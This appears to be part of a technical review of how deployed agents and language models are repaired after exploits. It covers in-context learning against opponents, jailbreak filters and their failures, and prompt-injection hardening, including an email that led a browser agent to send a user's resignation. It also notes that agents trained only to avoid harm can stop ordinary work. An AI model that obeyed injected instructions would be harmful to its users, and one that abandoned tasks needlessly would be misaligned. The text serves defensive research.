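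An ordinary policy, π_θ(a_t | s_t), gives the same action probabilities whenever the same state recurs. An in-context learner can respond to that state differently in its tenth game than in its first. If the network is a transformer, it reads the list directly, up to a maximum length called its context window. A recurrent network compresses the list into a fixed number of values, its hidden state, and updates them at every time step:

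$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

### An opponent who favours rock

Repeated rock-paper-scissors shows how fixed weights can produce changing play. Suppose an agent has trained against three kinds of opponent in equal numbers. Each kind plays a favourite move half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If a new opponent has played rock, paper and scissors n_R, n_P and n_S times, the probability that it favours rock is

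$$w_R = \frac{2^{n_R}}{2^{n_R} + 2^{n_P} + 2^{n_S}},$$

because an opponent who favours rock is twice as likely to play it as either of the others. The expected gain from playing paper next is (w_R − w_S)/4, where w_S is the probability that the opponent favours scissors.

| Opponent's moves so far | Probability that it favours rock | Expected gain from paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0 |
| Rock | 50% | 0.06 |
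| 3 rock, 1 paper, 1 scissors | 67% | 0.13 |
| 10 rock, 5 paper, 5 scissors | 94% | 0.23 |

A frozen network can do this if its weights encode the formula and its context supplies the counts. The agent can learn the formula in training, so nobody has to program it. During training, the agent plays a series of games against each opponent and keeps its context from one game to the next. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward for the series. An agent gets more reward by using what earlier games revealed than by playing every game alike, so training favours weights that lead it to use that information. Gradient-based meta-learning also prepares an agent to learn, but its weights still have to change after release.

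The learned rule depends on the opponents the agent trained against. An opponent who strictly alternated rock and scissors would keep the two counts nearly equal, so this agent would never detect the pattern. The example is also unusually easy because the opponent's move shows how every possible reply would have done, whereas a robot sees only the result of the action it took.

### Memory within a game and across games

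Several of the robots beaten by Gleave and colleagues' adversaries in 2019 already had memory. The victims in Kick and Defend and both sumo games used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and the adversary still won 93% of its games against the kicker. The runner in You Shall Not Pass had no memory.

Memory within a game can help a robot keep track of a ball or notice that its opponent has fallen. To recover from an exploit, the agent also needs to carry information from one game to the next, but programs commonly clear a recurrent network's hidden state when a new episode begins. Even if the program keeps the state, the agent must have learned to use it. The victims had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so remembering the last opponent would have been of limited use against the next.

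*TR-ICRL* (2026) traces the idea of acting on a changing context to RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. RL² trains a recurrent network over several episodes of the same task without clearing the network's state between episodes. In the RoboSumo tests described earlier, RL² agents did about as well as agents that continued ordinary training.

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict each next action in records of other agents learning, from their first episodes to their expert ones. Because the play in these records improves over time, a transformer that continues the pattern should improve too. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memorised solutions cannot explain why such networks improve on tasks very different from their training tasks, so the networks must be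 learning in some way as they process their context.

Learning through memory can be erratic. Zhang and colleagues saw sharp drops in Algorithm Distillation's results during testing. They suspect this happens because the total reward from a few episodes is a noisy guide to which actions helped, the same problem that slows policy-gradient training. In their remedy, which resembles a critic, the network predicts its future reward and writes the prediction into its context. This cut their measure of instability from 15.8% to 13.2% in one navigation task.

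### A hundred episodes with an unfamiliar partner

An exploited agent has to adapt to behaviour it did not encounter in training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of adaptation with cooperative partners. Two agents prepare and deliver dishes in a simulated kitchen, each seeing only a small area around itself. They gain points for correct deliveries and lose points for wrong ones.

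The researchers trained networks on about 150 million time steps of play with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement learning. They then paired the networks for 100 episodes each with partners that followed hand-written rules. These partners typically chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of all situations. Each partner kept the same policy throughout, so the network had plenty of time to infer it.

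The table gives average scores. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from examples of the task, and AMAGO-Offline learns from recorded games to maximise reward.

| Method | New partners | New partners and new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

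The averages partly reflect the partners' own ability. The most capable partners could finish dishes alone. On four of the six familiar layouts, an agent acting at random beside them scored 35 to 40 points, compared with 40 for the trained networks.

Changes within a run are better evidence about adaptation, and the networks' scores were on average little better in the last 20 episodes than in the first 20. Jing and colleagues tried extending the context to as many as 10,000 time steps, enlarging the networks, replacing the transformer with a recurrent network, and letting the networks see the partner's actions. Some of these changes raised scores a little, but none produced clear improvement during a run. The networks scored somewhat better with new partners of the same kind as in training, but they still adapted only weakly.

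This result is discouraging for recovery, especially since these partners were not trying to make the agent fail, as an attacker would. But it comes from one game and from networks trained only on that game. Jing and colleagues suggest testing language models next, because those models have much broader knowledge.

### StratFormer and the safety of a counter-strategy

In-context adaptation has done better when the designers knew which opponent habits to look for. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer to adjust to its opponent in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The game is small enough to calculate an equilibrium strategy and the best response to any opponent.

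StratFormer's input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation, along with a record of up to about 375 hands. In the first phase of training, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy and learns to predict its opponent's actions. In the second, it learns a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response. The weight on equilibrium play depends on the opponent's exploitability ε, in big blinds per hand:

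$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right).$$

The agent therefore learns the pure best response to opponents with obvious weaknesses and stays closer to equilibrium against strong ones.

Against 12 new opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. Against a player who called somewhat too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy, apparently because it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded.

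Doing well against an equilibrium opponent cannot establish that an agent is safe. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every game to someone who always chooses paper. Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it did only 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent. A proper test would train a new adversary against StratFormer. The results are also averages over 3,000 hands, so they don't show how long recovery takes, and Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

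### MemoPilot's notes between games

Language models can keep their memory as text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning for a frozen language model whose input contains its past attempts and their rewards. The designer decides whether to keep a full transcript of each attempt, a short lesson, or something in between.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained a language model to make that decision. Their system, MemoPilot, writes notes for a second model that plays the games and whose weights never change. After game t, the note-writing model G reads the record of the game, e_t, and its previous notes, and produces new ones:

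$$m_t = G_\theta(e_t, m_{t-1}).$$

The notes contain an analysis of the last game, a list of hypotheses about the opponent with the evidence for each, and advice for the next game. The player sees only the advice. During training, the researchers ran 16 parallel series against the same opponent and rewarded each set of notes based on how well the next game went compared with the other series. Rewarding notes based on the results of all later games worked much worse, probably because luck in those games obscured the effect of the advice.

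They tested MemoPilot in rock-paper-scissors and two-player limit poker against new opponents, which were language models instructed to follow particular strategies. Each rock-paper-scissors game had six rounds, and the score was rounds won minus rounds lost. In poker, the players replayed each deal with their positions swapped to reduce the effect of luck, and the score was the total chips won or lost. The table gives the average score over five games.

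| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier games | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from the same model before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Description of the opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| Counter-strategy written by an experienced player | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| MemoPilot's notes | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The player has no notes in its first game of rock-paper-scissors. If it scored its usual 0.43 in that game, it averaged about 4 out of a possible 6 in the next four games. It therefore improved within five games, while a monitor would need 21 to detect the exploited runner. MemoPilot also does not have to detect an attack before it starts adapting.

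Telling the player the opponent's actual strategy helped much less than MemoPilot's advice did, so the player also needed guidance on how to respond to that strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, MemoPilot's notes worked almost as well for a much larger player that had not been part of training, which suggests that a developer could add such a system to an existing agent.

### When old notes become wrong

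*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (a 2026 survey) points out that old examples can become actively wrong when the environment changes. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors agent's opponent has played rock 10 times and paper and scissors 5 times each, then starts to favour scissors. Rock's lead of five shrinks by an average of only a quarter per game, so the agent keeps playing paper for about 20 more games and loses about 5 points. If the opponent had switched after 200 games instead of 20, the agent would need about 200 games to correct its mistake.

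An agent that remembered only the last 10 games would lose the outdated evidence within 10 games. But it would also misjudge a steady opponent more often, because 10 games are a small sample.

Cai and colleagues tested this by having the player face one opponent for five games and another for the next five, while MemoPilot kept its notes throughout. In rock-paper-scissors, the player averaged 2.56 against the second opponent, compared with 3.28 when it met that opponent with no earlier notes. The outdated notes were worse than none, even though the player starting afresh had to play its first game without advice.

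In poker, the carried-over notes seemed to help, raising the average from 2.03 to 3.26, perhaps because some poker advice works against many opponents. But the benefit may not be reliable, since the average in a separate test was only 1.76 with a new opponent every five games and 1.21 with a new opponent every two games.

Notes that help an agent against one opponent can hurt it against another. In one published poker example, MemoPilot wrote notes after two games against an aggressive opponent, advising the player not to fold to raises and to raise more often. The player won 32 chips in the next game. Following the same advice would lose many chips against someone who raised only with strong cards.

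Cai and colleagues also gave the opponent a memory, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. MemoPilot's average in poker fell from 2.03 to 1.25, still well above the −1.36 without notes. Of their tests, this comes closest to a contest with a learning attacker, but the opponent had only a few games to learn. An attacker could practise against a private copy for much longer, and could change tactics once the agent had used its notes to settle on a reply. A later section covers this kind of manipulation, including planted false memories and the extortion of agents that learn in context.

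### Context, weights or both

A developer could also use the same experience to update the agent's weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two approaches using a language model with 9 billion weights. The model worked through 109 tasks in four environments: a software repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Tasks within an environment had much in common, so lessons from one could help with the next.

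The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers recorded its success rate before it learned from them. It then learned from those attempts and further ones on the same task. To adapt in context, the model received transcripts of earlier attempts and their results. To update its weights, the researchers used either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, or self-distillation. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a successful attempt or feedback from the task, and the model is trained to match the copy's predictions. Both methods changed only a small set of added weights.

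| Adaptation | Software | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context, successful attempts only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same context with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

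Context adaptation did much better than GRPO in three environments and about as well in the fourth, which had the most tasks. Using both gave the highest average, but the additional 2.2 percentage points are no larger than the typical variation between task orders. However, GRPO raised the average under all four rules the researchers tried for choosing which transcripts to keep.

The context also encouraged shortcuts. In the database tasks, the model increasingly submitted an answer without first running a test query. Adding GRPO largely restored this check, and the model still reused what it knew about its environment. An agent with a note about an exploit could similarly apply the remembered response without checking whether its current opponent is using that exploit.

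Full transcripts helped here but not in the games that Cai and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that a transcript of a successful software repair contains facts and steps that the model can copy, while a player must infer an opponent's habits from a record of moves. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* concludes that models given raw attempts and rewards behave more like imitators than reinforcement learners. That would seriously limit an agent that has lost every game to an exploit, because its record contains no successful reply to imitate.

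People can supply the missing examples. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), experts corrected an agent's writing and visual designs over 20 tasks each. The agent's unaided success rate improved by 4.5% to 12.9% with context adaptation and by 4.5% to 20.9% with weight updates. So with good corrections, a weight update can work about as well as memory even with few tasks to learn from.

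None of these tasks had an opponent. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one comparison, by Fallah and colleagues, in which weight updates beat context adaptation on an adversarial instruction-following task. The large advantage of context adaptation in ordinary tasks may therefore not carry over to an agent under attack.

### Making a repair last

A lesson in memory disappears when someone clears the memory or newer material replaces it, so an exploit that returns after a long absence could work again. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed about 76,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for past attempts. Transcripts of software work are long, so a model that saved both failures and successes, and dropped its oldest attempts to make room, had material from only about six earlier tasks when it reached the last of 22. If it stopped adding attempts once the space was full, it had material from about three.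 MemoPilot's notes are much shorter, at most 512 tokens, but the model has to leave out most of what happened.

To find out where the improvements were stored, Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had adapted through both memory and weight changes, then removed one or the other. One agent solved 43.8% of the software tasks with both, 32.1% with only the weight changes and 23.6% with only the memory. On the app tasks, the agents did worse than the unadapted model without their memory, while one agent kept most of its performance with memory alone. Each result comes from a single ordering of tasks the agent had already encountered, so it measures how much the agent retained rather than how well it would handle new tasks.

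A developer who needs both a fast and a lasting repair could therefore add a note after the first losses, then use the recorded games to train the weights. The note is easy to inspect, to delete if it proves wrong, and to copy to every agent in a fleet at once. But it changes the agent's behaviour just as new weights would, so tests run before the note was added no longer cover the agent in use. After the weight update, the developer should clear the memory and replay the exploit and its variants, because renewed losses would show that the repair was only in the memory.

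## Repairing deployed language models within hours or days

A released language model usually has fixed weights too, so an attack that works in one conversation can work again in the next. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads them follows them instead of its user's instructions. Other people can copy a successful attack without understanding why it works, so thousands of people may soon be using it.

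Most commercial language models run on the provider's own computers, so a repair can reach every user at once, an advantage that the owner of a robot often lacks. The provider can place a filter around the model, usually a much smaller language model that checks each request, and sometimes each reply, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. The provider can also train the model itself to resist the attack and deploy the new weights.

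Updating a filter takes less compute than retraining the main model, and it leaves the model's skills intact because the model's weights do not change. But the filter may start to block harmless requests. A filter that blocks hostile text also stops an agent that has to keep working while it reads that text. Retraining can protect such an agent, but it takes longer for a large model and can damage the model's other skills.

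### Noticing that an attack has worked

When somebody exploits a game-playing agent, its score falls. A language model has no comparable signal, because a user whose jailbreak succeeds is satisfied with the reply. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that a provider can recognise a harmful reply after sending it but not in time to stop it. Users often see a reply while the model is still writing it, and a careful check by a large model or a person takes too long. Providers can also learn of attacks by paying outsiders to report them, which helps if honest researchers tend to find the same attacks as criminals, and find them first.

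Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested a method that looks for working jailbreaks directly. It separates a suspicious prompt into the harmful request and the wording that disguises it, then tries the same disguise with other requests already known to be harmful. If the model answers those too, the disguise works. The method needs no labelled examples, and it found some new kinds of attack that a trained filter had missed. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues consider that false-alarm rate too high for automatic retraining, but they consider the method useful for alerting analysts.

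Some harmful requests have no disguise at all. They are plainly worded but concern a subject that nobody trained the filter to recognise. To find these, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, measure how far a conversation lies from everything in the filter's training data. They convert each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x), chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and calculate

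$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big),$$

where N(x) contains the ten nearest training examples. The score is close to 0 for a familiar subject and rises as the subject becomes less familiar. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do, and groups similar ones together. It alerts analysts only when a group has at least 30 members, because a single odd conversation is usually harmless. So unless a customer complains earlier, at least 30 conversations of the new kind have to take place before anyone looks at them.

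### A filter trained on one example

Peng and colleagues built the first benchmark for this kind of repair. They observed that even leading defences had failed publicly within hours of release, and asked how well a provider could do by responding quickly instead.

The benchmark contains six families of jailbreak, including ones that disguise a request, encode it, or approach it gradually over several messages. The researchers ran each family against three language models, all protected by the filter Llama Guard 2. They gave each defence a few successful attacks from each family, then tested it on new requests that used the same attacks and on others that used altered versions it had not seen.

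All five defences start by using a language model to summarise the strategy of an observed attack and write similar attacks aimed at other harmful goals, about 1,000 for each attack family. The defences differ in how they use these generated attacks.

| Defence | What changes after an attack |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attack's wording |
| Fine-tuned filter | The filter trains on the attacks and on harmless requests |
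| Statistical classifier | A simple classifier learns to separate numerical summaries of attacks and harmless requests |
| Filter with examples | The filter's input includes the five known attacks most similar to the new request |
| Added instructions | The system appends a reminder of the model's principles to the request |

The fine-tuned filter worked best. It was trained on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless requests, changing only a small set of added weights. Given one example from each attack family, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same form by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Text patterns also cut the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 15, but did much worse on altered versions, probably because they matched particular wording.

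The difference between a 240-fold and a 15-fold reduction matters because attackers can try again. An attack that originally succeeded half the time would, after the repair, succeed about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.3% in an altered form. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 altered versions would have a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 4% for 20 attempts in the original form. Agents in Go and the robot games also failed against variants after a repair, though in those cases the attackers trained specifically against the repaired agent.

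Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When trained only on the observed attacks, the fine-tuned filter let through an average of 12% of original and altered attacks combined. Adding 1,000 generated examples per family reduced this to about 1.3%. The number of examples seemed to matter more than having the most capable model write them, and some generated attacks did not follow the strategy they were meant to copy.

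Every defence also blocked more harmless requests than before, though the fine-tuned filter blocked only slightly more. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training examples unchanged. The test somewhat favoured the filter, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection of conversations, WildChat. A business whose customers write differently might see more refusals.

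The benchmark measures speed in examples rather than hours, and excludes the time needed to find the first example. Peng and colleagues recommend relying on such repairs only when individual failures do limited harm. They also warn that attackers who understand the repair method might design attacks around it, but they did not test this possibility.

### How quickly a frozen filter goes out of date

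Piet and colleagues studied what happens to a filter over a longer period, using data from February to December 2023 with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. Some of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew each day's jailbreaks at random, weighted by popularity, so part of the record simulates how attacks spread.

A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then had a filter retrain itself every week. It labelled the latest requests as attacks or harmless and added them to its training data, treating its own labels as correct. At a setting that wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, weekly retraining reduced missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%. This worked as well as retraining each week on human labels.

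Training the filter only on its own judgements can work when attacks change gradually. A filter that recognises most of this week's slightly altered attacks can learn their new features, which help it recognise next week's. If an attack is completely new, the filter labels it harmless and may then learn to be more confident in the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added the separate search for working jailbreaks. They assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or did not try to get around it, so the gradual change in their data does not show how determined attackers would respond.

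Even a low error rate can affect many people. A service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly block about 10,000 of them at the setting Piet and colleagues used.

### Sixteen to 24 hours at Sangfor

The best evidence on repair times comes from a commercial product. Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated its filter since April 2026. The filter is a language model with 1.7 billion weights that reads conversations between customers and larger models. When it misses a new threat, analysts confirm the failure and supply a description with at least 30 examples, and software then carries out most of the repair.

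| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Analysts confirm the threat and prepare the examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 new examples | 5 hours |
| The system checks them and selects a training set | 3 hours |
| The filter trains on eight graphics processors | 6 hours |

That makes 16 hours in all. If the new version narrowly misses the required standard, a round of reinforcement learning adds about 8 more. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job, because they labelled the examples by hand and often repeated the training several times.

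Half the new examples are harmless. For a new harmful subject, they cover the same subject with a legitimate purpose, such as asking for advice on avoiding gambling. Without them, the filter could learn to block everything that mentions the subject.

The selection stage runs the current filter on every example eight times and keeps all the examples that it ever gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. The easy examples matter because the filter's mistakes tend to be mostly of one kind, either missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. The original version caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, and it wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play. Training only on the difficult examples lowered the final score by about 9 points in both cases, much as the runner in You Shall Not Pass lost other skills when it practised only against the adversary.

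Each round trains the unmodified base model on the selected examples from every round so far. This takes more computation than updating the latest version, but it reduces forgetting and lets the company discard a bad round without affecting the next. The system releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines the share of harmful requests that the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

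Of the six threats in the table, the first, fifth and sixth disguise familiar requests, and the others involve new subjects. *AdaptiveGuard*, in the last column, is an earlier design that updates itself when a prompt looks unfamiliar.

| Threat | Original filter | After its repair | After all six repairs | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic language | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
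| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

The repairs lasted through later rounds, and the filter kept its general ability. Between the original and final versions, its scores rose on five of six public safety tests and fell by a quarter of a point on the sixth. It also scored between 92 and 97 on separate collections of attacks that used other researchers' published versions of the three disguises, so it had learned more than the wording of its training examples.

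*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) failed on the two kinds of misinformation because those requests looked ordinary. Its detector did not flag them, so the system never updated, and the quality of its training method made no difference.

In about two months, Sangfor's system resolved 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data they produced was poor. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

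Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days. If they arrived at even intervals and each took 16 to 24 hours to fix after detection, the filter would have a known, unrepaired weakness between 16% and 25% of the time. With the old procedure, the figure would be between 41% and 92%. But if attackers found a new weakness every day, even the faster procedure would leave one open at least two-thirds of the time.

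A provider could save the training time by storing attacks in a memory that the filter consults. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for newly published attacks, summarises their strategies and adds them to its memory without human help. Ming and colleagues object that such a filter must encounter an attack before storing it, and often fails to recognise variants. They also deliberately keep a person at the start of every round, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples, which the next section examines.

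### Filters against attackers who adapt

Fixed tests have been a poor guide to how well language-model defences withstand determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found that almost no attacks succeeded. The defences included filters, special instructions and models trained to resist attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a November 2026 paper, explains the difference by noting that real attackers can read the system's response and revise their next attempt, whereas the prompts in a fixed collection never change.

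Those 12 defences stayed the same while the attackers worked on them. When developers can repair a filter quickly, breaking it once does not show that the approach has failed. How well the approach works depends largely on how long each new attack takes to find, how long it goes unnoticed, and how much of the attacker's work the repair undoes.

None of the filter studies measured all of these. Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance. Real users got past Sangfor's filter, which makes that record more convincing than a laboratory test, but nobody knows how many of them were responding to the previous repair. A proper test would give attackers repeated access to the filter after every update and count successful attacks over many rounds, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

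Few such tests exist for agents that use the web, either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes earlier tests of these agents' defences against adapting attackers as limited in scope. It lets an attacker revise a malicious page over up to ten rounds, using the defended agent's responses. The defence stays fixed throughout, so only the attacker adapts.

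### The Atlas loop

A browser agent must read pages and messages that anyone could have written, so the provider cannot rely on refusing suspicious text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find and repair weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent before outsiders exploit them.

The loop begins with a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. This attacker sends hostile text to a simulator, which runs a copy of the agent and reports all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the text, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version. It earns a reward for making the agent carry out a harmful task, which may take tens or hundreds of steps.

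OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the hostile instructions in these attacks and continue with the user's task, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's input and other safeguards. When it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put the resulting attacks through the same process.

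In one published example, an email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After finding this new class of attack, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the updated agent detects the email and asks the user what to do.

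The attacker resembles the adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained in 2019, but it works for the defender and can read the agent's private reasoning, which an outsider can't. This access should help OpenAI find some weaknesses first, though its opponents may find others by trying ideas that the attacker never tries.

OpenAI's post does not include attack success rates from before or after the update, or the time the repair took. Stopping the resignation email therefore shows only that the update works on one known attack. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be completely "solved" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as including "rapid response loops" among its main investments, so the company treats repair as permanent work.

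### Later results from OpenAI

OpenAI published figures for this general approach in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained together with a varied population of defending models. In each round, the attacker may plant an instruction by altering one part of what a defender reads, such as a search result. The attacker earns a reward if the defender obeys the instruction, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its own task. Software checks that each attack uses only powers a real attacker would have.

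Training against many defenders should prevent the attacker from learning the quirks of just one. Wallace and colleagues argue that this variety is necessary because models quickly overfit to small sets of attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The training used about as much computation as OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs on its finished models, so few organisations could replicate it.

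The company's summary, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), reports large improvements:

- One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.
- GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best model from four months earlier. In a direct injection, the user supplies the hostile text.
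- GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of an earlier public contest against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. But GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so the 0.05% figure reflects an attacker that could not adapt to what GPT-5.6 had learned. KataGo also beat the adversaries it had trained against, but researchers then trained new ones that beat it. An equivalent test of GPT-5.6 would use an attacker that starts training after GPT-5.6 is finished.

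These improvements took months and several new models, so they provide little evidence of how fast OpenAI can repair a particular weakness. But they suggest that repeated attack and retraining can produce broad gains without making a model less useful, which was much harder in Go and the robot games.

Indirect injection, where the hostile text comes from a third party, remains the larger problem for agents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that, in OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. At that rate, about one indirect attack in 35 would succeed, and an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Even with a resistance rate this high, developers may still have much to repair quickly.

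### When more attacks make a weaker repair

A loop that collects successful attacks can collect the same one thousands of times. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked a small language model on the same practice tasks, and the researchers then trained the model to resist the successful attacks. They then tested the model against three kinds of attack it had not seen. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the number of attacks each attacker collected.

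| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the original model | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked tasks after retraining, strongest new attack | 47.5% | 27.5% |

Training against the better attacker produced a weaker defender. According to He and colleagues, this was partly because of repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it can earn more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both attackers had a safeguard meant to encourage variety, but it measured differences in the text, so rewording an old trick could satisfy it. The defender may have learned to resist a few tricks very well while remaining vulnerable to others.

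The final test had only 40 tasks, so the difference between the two results, 19 hijacked tasks and 11, could be partly luck. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks worked before any training. But Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four settings the researchers tried, which makes it more credible.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, describes each successful attack as a combination of basic strategies. It gives the attacker an extra reward when an attack works in a way the known strategies don't explain. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts hijacked models trained with PIPETTE on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a low success rate on a fixed collection of attacks, because these attackers adapted to the repaired model.

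PIPETTE also changes how the defending agent learns. If training only rewards an agent for avoiding the harmful action, the agent can succeed by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious, which leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE therefore scores individual words in the agent's reasoning and actions, strengthening those that serve the user's request and weakening those that serve the planted request. The hardened version of one model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening.

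Training a model on attacks that resemble an observed one can help a provider close a known weakness quickly. Peng and colleagues trained on such attacks and got good results against variants of the observed attack. However, even 1,000 similar attacks may do little to protect the model against the next weakness. That seems to require searching for attacks that work differently.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

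The fastest published cycle for changing a large model's weights was built for a purpose other than repair. Cursor makes a programming tool in which a language model called Composer reads and edits a user's code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

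Coding models usually learn in simulated programming environments. A computer is easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is not. Cursor avoids the problem by learning from real users:

1. The current version of Composer works for users, and the software records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards. For example, it is a good sign if an edit stays in the code, and a bad one if the user sends a complaint.
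3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. If it has not become significantly worse at anything they measure, Cursor releases it.

The short cycle also keeps the training data up to date, since nearly all of it comes from the current version of the model. Older data would make training harder and the model more likely to exaggerate behaviour that had already stopped helping.

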